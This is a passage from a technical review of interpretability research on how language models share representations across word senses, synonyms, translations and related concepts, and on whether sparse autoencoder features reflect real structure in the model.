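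In LLaMA-2-13B, the sense accounts for about 4 percent of the increase in the first layer and 37 percent in the last. Most of the change happens in the first quarter of the network, and after that *R* moves up and down. For LLaMA-2-70B, Ait Hou and Hwa report averages over all layers of 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms. The difference is nearly half of the whole range from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense, which is about 0.09.

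These figures probably overstate the importance of the word. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA process text from left to right, so in "The coach was late because of traffic", the hidden state at "coach" cannot use "traffic" to distinguish the two senses. This may be why *R* falls further in BERT, which uses the whole sentence. WordNet's synonyms are also often near-synonyms, so some of the gap between "coach" and "bus" may reflect a real difference in meaning.

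### When shared spelling passes for a shared feature

A neuron that responds to an ambiguous word can be mistaken for evidence of superposition. When a neuron responds to texts about both lenders and riversides, researchers usually conclude that the model has packed two unrelated concepts into it. But if all those texts contain the word "bank", the neuron may be responding only to that word. Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard scores to sentences with ambiguous words, and in about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly mixed neuron, the two inputs shared a word.

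The features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36 percent of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. Using a dictionary four times as large barely changed that share. A researcher who finds that the two senses of "coach" share twenty features might conclude that the model links buses with trainers, when some of those features only respond to the token, whatever its meaning.

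These features may not all be about the token, however. A feature for nouns would also respond equally to both senses of "coach". The example Ait Hou and Hwa discuss in most detail is active for 232 different ambiguous words and on almost half of all inputs. They say it encodes word form, but a feature that common can't identify any particular word.

In GPT-2 small, less than 1 percent of the neurons in any layer had very different activations for the two senses of a word. Replacing the activations of 142 neurons selective for one sense with their averages made the model worse at predicting text with that sense but hardly changed its predictions for the other. Doing the same to neurons that responded equally to both senses had little effect on predictions for either. So the model seems to rely largely on a small group of neurons to distinguish a financial bank from a river bank, even though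 most of the activity at "bank" is the same for both.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove the effect of the word itself. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations of a synonym from those of the word, and found the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 directions reduced the gap between pairs of the same word in two senses and pairs of synonyms by 37 to 51 percent, and removing 50 reversed it. However, 62 differences span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 takes away most of what separates these particular words from their synonyms. The result would mean more if the same directions worked for other words.

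### How long the word survives

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token from its own hidden state in each layer of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. If hidden states gradually turned from words into meanings, one would expect accuracy to fall steadily with depth instead.

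To see how much shared words affect similarity, Rizwan and colleagues used sets of three texts. For example, the first might be "The cougar is chasing the deer", the second "A puma is running after the deer", and the third "The deer is chasing the cougar". The second means the same as the first, but the third shares more words with the first. A layer passed if the two texts with the same meaning were closer to each other than either was to the third.

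Failures occurred at every depth but were most common around the middle of the network, in roughly the same layers where the token was hardest to recover. Several other tests of meaning, such as retrieving relevant documents, also gave poor results there. Wording can mislead most where the token is least readable because a linear probe for one token and the similarity of two whole texts measure different things. Two texts with the same words in another order can have similar averages even if no single token is easy to recover. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the middle layers suppress the wording before they have organised the meaning.

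Further training helps only partly. Models trained to follow instructions behaved like the original models up to about the middle layers and did better in later ones. Models trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings were almost perfect when the third text named a different person or place, but they still often failed when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or swapped who did what to whom.

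These failures cause practical errors. BERTScore, a common metric, grades summaries by comparing hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that copied a lot of wording without being summaries, and BERTScore rated these at least as highly as the real summary in 64 percent of cases. BARTScore, which instead uses the probability of generating a text, did so in 20 percent. Edits to a model's weights can also spread to prompts with similar wording. After an edit, the top answer changed for 57 percent of unrelated prompts that shared words with the edited one and 49 percent of those that did not. Shared wording therefore made the side effects somewhat worse, but most would have happened without it.

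### Translations and alphabets

Translations are a stricter test because a sentence and its translation may share no tokens. Serbian lets researchers separate the effect of the language from that of the alphabet, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. Software can convert a text from one alphabet to the other without changing any words, but the tokens become completely different.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the active sparse autoencoder features for 30 Serbian sentences in five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion weights. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for either. The index averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rephrasing a sentence in the same alphabet gave about 0.54, so switching alphabets,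 which changes every token, affected the features slightly less than changing the words. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between alphabets rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell by about half.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) followed in June with a larger study of 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. It used all 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model and changed one property at a time. The last column converts the index into the share of each text's features that the other text also activates, assuming both texts activate the same number of features.

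| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard index | Approximate share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| All three | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All three and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

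These are averages over layers. For English and the Russian paraphrase, the index peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. The index is based on a small number of features, since each text activated only about 10 to 20, and only at its last token. That token is often a full stop in both languages, which could produce some overlap, but the same applies to the unrelated sentences. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is therefore good evidence that some features depend on meaning. Karne did not change any of these features, so it is not known whether the model uses them the same way in every language.

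Shared features are also less reliable for rare forms of a language. Karne took features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and checked whether they were active for other versions of the same sentence. In layer 53, they were inactive for 7 percent of English paraphrases, 26 percent of Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and 35 percent of those in Cyrillic. In layer 16, the figures were 15, 21 and 21 percent. Serbian is much rarer than English or Russian on the web, and the Cyrillic version is probably rarer than the Latin one.

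Hidden states show a similar pattern once the crowding is corrected. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) wrote 1,200 sentences about 40 properties, such as being hot, in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. In four models with roughly 3 to 5 billion weights, raw cosine similarity mostly grouped the sentences by language. After Godoy Ortiz removed the few directions along which hidden states varied most, sentences about the same property became the most similar in many layers, followed by those about related properties. Halfway through a Llama model, the nearest of 40 sentences in another language was the right match 61 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent before the removal and 2.5 percent by chance.

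Godoy Ortiz also used a distance that gives more weight to directions in which hidden states usually vary little. By this measure, close translations were always the nearest pairs, but free rewordings, such as "the object is hot" and "it has a very high temperature", were farther apart than sentences about different topics. Meaning accounts for large differences between hidden states, but word choice adds many smaller ones that ordinary cosine similarity can hide.

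### Shared and separate parts

What a word keeps to itself is not just its token. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split hidden states for words used in different grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, into four parts:

*M*(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class).

Here μ is the average over everything, α is what "walk" has in common as a noun and a verb, β is what the verb "walk" shares with other verbs, and γ is the remainder, specific to "walk" as a verb. γ would be zero if models built representations only by adding shared components, but it was nonzero in all six pretrained models and grew from layer to layer.

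γ can be non-zero even when a word is regular. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class never interacted. Networks with a non-linear step still developed a tiny but detectable γ in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Networks without that step cannot produce a non-zero γ. Some of what looks like special knowledge about a word may therefore be a by-product of the network's arithmetic.

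The same reasoning should apply to "cougar" and "puma". They begin with separate embeddings, and in the first layer their shared sense adds very little to the similarity between synonyms. By a quarter of the way through the model, shared sense typically accounts for a quarter to a third of the similarity due to word and sense combined, and in most models it reaches 35 to 40 percent in the last layer. Features that stay active when the language, alphabet and wording change are most common in the lower-middle layers, where the two texts in Karne's larger study shared nearly three quarters of their active features.

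In the later layers, overlap between languages falls but overlap between synonyms does not. This is likely because later layers prepare the next token. Mostly the same English words can follow "cougar" and "puma", but the next word after a Serbian sentence will probably be Serbian. In Karne's measurements, the overlap between an English sentence and its paraphrase stayed roughly constant across layers, while the overlap between languages declined through the second half of the network.

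The representations of synonyms overlap more than one would guess from their tokens, but they are not identical at any layer. A fact attached to the shared part should be available under both names, whereas one attached to the embedding or early states of "cougar" may never be available under "puma". This would explain why many of the edits that Niu and colleagues examined did not carry over to synonyms.

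## Are the shared features in the model, or made by the tool that finds them?

There are many ways to write a vector as a sum. For example, (2, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) plus (0, 1), and also 1.5 × (1, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, −1). In the same way, the hidden state for "lion" could be the sum of vectors for "feline", "large" and "maned", or of a vector for "African wildlife" and an unnamed remainder. Probes and category vectors show that the states for related animals have something in common, but not whether the model divides what they share into separate parts.

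Sparse autoencoders are trained to pick sums with few terms. If a model builds each hidden state from a few features, this training should lead to those features. But a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary for any set of vectors, even those of an untrained network, so a dictionary entry for big cats does not by itself show that the model has a big-cat feature.

### From hidden states to labelled features

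A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on hidden states recorded while a language model processes ordinary text. The language model's weights stay fixed. The encoder has a vector **e**ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ for each entry in the dictionary, and computes how active that entry is for a hidden state *h*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder has a direction **d**ᵢ for each entry, which we can take to have length 1. It reconstructs the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active entries, plus a constant vector **b**:

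*ĥ* = **b** + *f*₁ **d**₁ + *f*₂ **d**₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. Raising λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* most active entries for each token.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the penalty to train dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, about two thirds of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

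The entries have no labels after training. To label one, researchers usually collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They can check the label by asking a language model to pick out other texts that activate the entry, using only the label as a guide. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for dictionaries of 32,768 entries. The labels scored 0.72 on average, and guessing would score 0.5.

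### Four big-cat features

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such dictionaries, has a page for each entry. The table shows four entries about big cats. Gemma 2 9B-IT is the version of Gemma 2 9B that Google trained to follow instructions. The fragment "etah" is the end of "cheetah".

| Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Entry | Some of the tokens it raises most | Tokens that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
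| Gemma 2 9B-IT | 20 | 131,072 | 113943 | Panther, leopard, etah, Puma, Jaguar | 0.006% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 16,384 | 9462 | lion, feline, tiger | 0.189% |
| GPT-2 small | Before the first | 24,576 | 12044 | lion, tiger, gorilla, elephant, wolf | 0.022% |
| GPT-2 small | Before the first | 24,576 | 24206 | Tiger, Leopard, Jaguar, Panther, Rhino | 0.026% |

These lists show only the effect of each entry on the output, so they are not direct evidence that big cats share features. They come from comparing the entry's direction with the unembeddings, ignoring the layers in between. An entry that raises "etah" would have the same list whether it is active on the token "che" or on a passage about fast animals.

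The two Gemma entries are also hard to compare because they come from different versions of the model, different layers and dictionaries of different sizes. "Lion" and "tiger" are both near the top of the tokens that entry 9462 raises, but neither is among the ten that entry 113943 raises most. This difference does not show that Gemma represents leopards and pumas separately from lions and tigers.

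In GPT-2 small, the dictionary describes hidden states before the first layer, which are just embeddings plus position vectors. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors as embeddings and unembeddings, so the list for Neuronpedia's lion entry is roughly a list of tokens with embeddings similar to that of "lion". It shows that the embeddings for "lion", "tiger" and "gorilla" overlap, which word co-occurrence could explain, but not how the model processes lions. The list for the tiger entry also includes "Typhoon", possibly because Tiger, Leopard, Jaguar, Panther and Typhoon are all names of tanks or military aircraft.

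The automatic labels are not reliable either. One language model labeled entry 113943 as "specific animal prints and brands", while another labeled the same entry as big cats. Neuronpedia's label for entry 9462 is about lions and tigers, especially as metaphors or symbols. But this entry is active on about one token in 530, or nearly 6,000 of the sample's 3.1 million tokens. Lions and tigers are less common than that in ordinary text, so the entry must also be active, perhaps weakly, on many passages that the label does not describe.

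### Evidence for real features

If a dictionary describes something in the model, similar entries should appear when researchers train a new model and a new dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers from different random starts, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 entries on each transformer's MLP. For each entry in one dictionary, they found the entry in the other whose activity across tokens matched it best. The median correlation between these matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' own neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single model, but remained agnostic about whether models are made of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

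Templeton and colleagues found that entries with similar directions had related meanings. Entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were close to an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. Entries for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world were further still. The bridge entry was also active on descriptions of the bridge in other languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed the bridge entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

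That last result is good evidence that the model uses the direction. The neighbourhoods are weaker evidence, because word2vec also places related words close together without a dictionary of features. They show that the hidden states for related things overlap, but this overlap would exist however the tool divided it into features.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case that the features are in the model. They assume that every hidden state is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed set, and that the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. From this they prove that no other dictionary can describe the states exactly with fewer active entries at a time, and that a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many.

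They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

The theory predicts that a dictionary too small for all the features will contain the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. The overlap was mostly 0 and never more than 15 percent for principal components, an older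 way to find directions in data.

This is hard to explain if the features are arbitrary. But embedding models do a different task from models that predict the next token, and even in this case, about 30 percent of the features in a fairly small dictionary did not persist.

### How features split

Larger dictionaries often replace a general feature with several specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer transformer, the smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and a larger dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

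Splitting can therefore reveal something real, but it also makes the number of cat features found in a model depend partly on dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary has about a 50% chance of having an entry for an animal, a city or a food when the word's frequency is roughly one divided by the number of entries that are ever active. With a million such entries, that frequency is one in a million tokens. Such a dictionary would almost certainly have an entry for "lion" but might not have one for "caracal".

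A model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no entry for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, a dictionary could describe a caracal with entries for cats, tufted ears and Africa.

### How "lion" can absorb "feline"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome form of splitting, called feature absorption. A general entry stays inactive in some cases where it should be active, because a more specific entry has taken over its role.

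Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for what all cats share and another for what distinguishes lions. The state for a house cat is (1, 0) and the state for a lion is (1, 1). A dictionary with separate features has the directions (1, 0) for "feline" and (0, 1) for "lion". A dictionary with absorption has the same "feline" direction, but its "lion" direction is (0.71, 0.71), which already includes the feline part. The table shows how active each dictionary entry needs to be.

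| | Separate: "feline" | Separate: "lion" | Absorption: "feline" | Absorption: "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both animals perfectly, but the penalty for the lion is 2λ with separate features and 1.41λ with absorption, so training favours absorption. The encoder can easily produce this pattern, since the dot product with (1, −1) is 1 for the house cat and 0 for the lion.

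The resulting entry is active on house cats and any other cat without its own entry, but not on lions. Anyone who labels it from the texts that activate it will call it "feline" and not notice the gap. The model's hidden state for the lion still contains the feline component, and only the dictionary's description of it has changed.

Absorption can also make the entries for related concepts more similar. If we add a third coordinate for what distinguishes tigers, a dictionary with separate features has "lion" and "tiger" entries at right angles. With absorption, the directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The entries for two related animals can therefore be neighbours because each has absorbed the same general feature. This may explain some of the neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet.

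Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in an artificial setting with four known features. The sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, as "lion" does with "feline", the entry for the more specific feature absorbed the general one.

Researchers studied real models using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one entry was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where an entry specific to that word was active instead. The "short" entry was only about a fifth as similar to the direction for the letter S as the general entry was, but about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first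 letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the entry's direction, switching it off had little effect.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is harder to check for in a "feline" feature, because nobody has a complete list of the passages in which a model should represent something as a cat.

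### When a family shares one entry

The opposite can also happen, with one general (parent) entry replacing all the specific (child) ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also call this absorption in *HiPACE*, and they work out when it lowers the loss. Suppose a text activates *k* members of a family, such as several big cats, and each member's vector is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and an individual direction of length α. Their version of the loss adds a fixed penalty λ for each active entry, however strongly it activates.

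With one entry per animal, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λ*k*. With only the shared entry, the cost is λ plus an error of α²*k*. The shared entry is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for a text with two cats and 0.33 for a text with four. For a text with only one cat, the entry for that animal is always better. So if a researcher finds a single entry for big cats, rather than one each for lions and tigers, this may mainly reflect a high λ or how often these animals appear in the same texts.

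Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in public dictionaries for Pythia-160M, using word families from WordNet. Their original measure scored single dictionary entries, but they found that it depended mainly on family size. They then developed a measure of how much better the entries matched a family's shared direction than the directions of its members. Across the families they had set aside for testing, this measure followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not produce correlations this strong.

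In layer 6, adding the family's direction to the model's hidden states made the word for the category more likely, but adding a member's direction had the same median effect. This evidence supports a shared region for each family, but not a distinct entry for the category.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two sparse autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same training data. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, first by encoder vector and then by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

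Two dictionaries of 131,072 entries, trained from different random seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. For example, one was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87.

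The 30 percent figure does not apply to all dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active entries. Older designs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty were also more stable than TopK. But their results show that a single dictionary is not a complete list of a model's features, and they recommend treating it as a useful way to divide up the hidden states.

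Both Gemma entries in the table come from Gemma Scope, a collection whose dictionaries all started from the same random seed, according to Google DeepMind. Agreement between these dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that a big-cat entry would reappear with a different seed.

The features a dictionary finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one dictionary design in Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough for the model to predict text from the reconstructed states nearly as well as it did with the reference. But only 2 percent of the features matched those of the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard, rising to 29 percent with 50 million tokens. A dictionary can apparently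 represent the hidden states well as a whole before its individual features have settled.

### Stable subspaces

An entry with no match in another dictionary may still be meaningful, because two dictionaries can cover the same part of the space with different directions. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none of them would count as a match.

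If the hidden states lie mostly along the three axes, the run that found those axes gets a lower activity penalty, because it needs only one active entry for each state. If the states are spread evenly over the space, like the weekdays around their circle, no single set of directions is best, and the set that training finds may depend on the random start.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains much of the disagreement between seeds. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52 percent of entries reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. This result is more favourable than the one for Llama, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

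Switching off a set of stable entries damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable entries mentioned fragments of words 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable entries. Stable entries more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings. An entry for felines is therefore more likely to be stable than one for the letters "ig", though Gerasimov and colleagues did not test animals specifically.

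The main directions spanned by the unstable entries in one run also accounted for those in other runs. An artificial example with 20 known features in a plane showed how this can happen, as each run found roughly the right plane but divided it differently.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable entries had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, so finding the same region again is not very difficult. The result makes it plausible, but does not establish, that a small "cat" subspace would be stable even if the entries inside it were not.

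### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs hidden states, how easy its entries are to label, and whether the entries help detect or change specific information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good scores on these measures show that the autoencoder has found real features.

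The first test used vectors of 100 numbers, generated from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time, and dictionaries with exactly 3,200 entries. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

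Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a dictionary that is too small will find only the common features, but these dictionaries had an entry for every feature. The test was harder than most real cases in one respect, because it had 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' own experiments on Gemma-2-2B had 80 to 320 active entries in 2,304 dimensions.

In the experiments on real models, they prevented parts of the sparse autoencoder from learning. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder did. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

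| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of labelling | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is not fully random, because an entry that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it. That is far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions, but it would not count as a match in the comparisons between seeds. The scores therefore do not show that an entry has the same direction as a feature in the model. Labels are especially weak evidence of this, because they depend on when an entry is active, not on its direction. An entry with a fixed random direction could be labelled "big cats" if its encoder had learned to recognise them.

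Reproducibility is a better test than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries reappeared from one seed to another, although many could still get plausible labels that scored well.

### Entries that miss similar texts

Even when a label accurately describes the texts that activate an entry, other texts of the same kind may fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated an entry and had it write ten similar ones. The entry's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This method doesn't use labels, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

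Tian and colleagues tested entries from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B, and most scored well. Of the 1,347 that were easiest to label, 82 (6 percent) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2 percent) on at most a fifth. But the researchers had already excluded about four fifths of the entries, mostly because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Poor test texts do not explain the failures, since human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate an entry as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83 percent for texts that did activate it.

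Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. Absorption would have this effect, because a larger dictionary has more specific entries that can activate in place of general ones. An inactive "feline" entry is therefore weak evidence that a model does not treat a caracal as a cat.

### Do dictionaries contain a family tree?

If big cats share a "feline" feature, which in turn implies "animal", the entries in a dictionary should form a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for such a hierarchy. A parent should be more general than its children, and the children should resemble one another. Whenever a child is active, its parent should be active too, and usually at least as strongly. When a parent is active, at least one of its children should often be active too.

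The tests used six kinds of sparse autoencoder on models that process images, so the results may not carry over to text. The autoencoders' dictionaries of features did contain sensible groups. One had an entry for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below those. Angels were also in the bird group, presumably because they have wings. An entry for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables. These look different, but the image model had learned from captions, so the shared word produced what looked like a shared concept. The same can happen with "coach" in a language model.

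Most of the hierarchies had only two or three levels, and parent and child activations were often inconsistent. Even when both were active, the parent's activation tended to be weaker when the child's was stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Designs that build a hierarchy into the dictionary did not solve the problem. One ensured that parents and children were active together, but its parents were no more general than its children.

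Peng and colleagues got a more encouraging result with text. They looked for entries matching each level of three known hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species). At every level, the best matches were in the two largest dictionaries, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 entries. Some parent concepts were present in small dictionaries, harder to find in medium-sized ones, and present again in large ones. Splitting may therefore be partly a problem with medium-sized dictionaries. Someone using one might find entries for lions and leopards but none for cats in general, and wrongly conclude that the model has no general cat feature.

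This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, because the average over all entries can fall if the new ones are poor, even if a particular general entry improves. It is harder to reconcile with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found at every size they tested. The theory requires the right level of sparsity, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. The two groups also studied different kinds of models: Peng and colleagues used embedding models, while Chanin and colleagues used models that predict text.

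### Testing an entry for felines

Chanin and colleagues' method could show whether a single dictionary entry carries the "feline" feature. They train a classifier on the activity of the best entry, then the best two, then the best three and so on, and see when its accuracy stops rising. A large jump in accuracy after adding the "lion" entry would mean that the general entry had missed lions. Comparing the result with an ordinary linear probe on the hidden states would show how much information the dictionary had lost.

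Repeating the test with several seeds and dictionary sizes would show whether the feline information always ends up in one entry or in a different group of entries each time. If the groups differ but span the same few directions, the component that lions and tigers share is in the model, and the tool creates the boundaries between entries. Studies that count the features shared by two synonyms or translations would then also need to compare groups of entries, because a different dictionary could give a different count for the same pair of hidden states.

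## Does changing one concept change its relatives?

The hidden states for "lion" and "tiger" could overlap without the model using what they have in common, because later layers might use only the parts that differ. Changing one concept and testing the other therefore gives stronger evidence than measuring similarity. If a change to "lion" alters the model's answers about tigers, the two concepts share something that affects the output. The test also needs comparison concepts that are less related to lions, such as trout and trucks, because an edit that damages the whole model will change its answers about tigers too.

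Changing a model's weights tests more directly than changing its activations whether related concepts share representations. A change to the hidden state at "lion" lasts for one run, and the model will process the next text about tigers exactly as before. Experiments on activations therefore test sharing indirectly, for instance by finding a component in the representations of some animals and checking that it has the same effect in others. A change to the weights persists, so a researcher can teach the model something about lions and then ask it about tigers. Hinton's argument that a fact about chimpanzees should partly carry over to gorillas concerns this kind of change.

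### Neurons and features that animals share

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Pythia-12B that the concepts of individual animals share with the concept "animal". For a concept such as "dog", they measured how well each neuron's activity separated 400 sentences about dogs from 1,000 sentences about other things, and counted neurons above a fixed threshold as experts on dogs. Of the neurons that were experts on all four of dog, cat, horse and cheetah, 42 percent were also experts on "animal". The share was about 8 percent when they replaced the four animals with members of another category, such as items of clothing, and below 1 percent when they used random concepts.

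The more expert neurons two words shared, the more similar people judged them to be. The correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 correlation between different people's judgments. "Dog" and "cat" also shared more expert neurons with each other than with "animal". This shows only that the representations overlap, because the researchers did not change any neurons. They considered activating the neurons that "animal" and "dog" share, but decided against it because the result would depend on how many they chose and they had no clear prediction of what the model would write. So nobody knows whether switching off the neurons common to dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs would make the model worse on all four animals.

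In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) intervened on groups of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across a prompt (a correlation above 0.9), dropped features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, and treated each connected cluster as a group. On a prompt about China's capital, switching off the China group removed "Beijing", which had a probability of 97 percent, and made "Madrid" the most likely answer at 39 percent. When they also amplified the group for Nigeria, the model usually answered about Nigeria instead. Replacing one country with another worked in 96 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent when they changed only the most influential single feature.

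With the group for China switched off, the model's answer, "Madrid", is wrong but still a capital. The group seems to contain what distinguishes China from other countries, so the model keeps what they have in common. Switching off one country's group also left the model's answers about other countries intact. These results would make sense if a concept has shared and specific parts and the intervention removes mainly the specific ones, though the 1 percent filter may have excluded the most widely shared features. Some related knowledge also survived in a translation task. When Deng and colleagues switched off the group for "fish" and amplified the one for "run", the model produced a Spanish word for "river".

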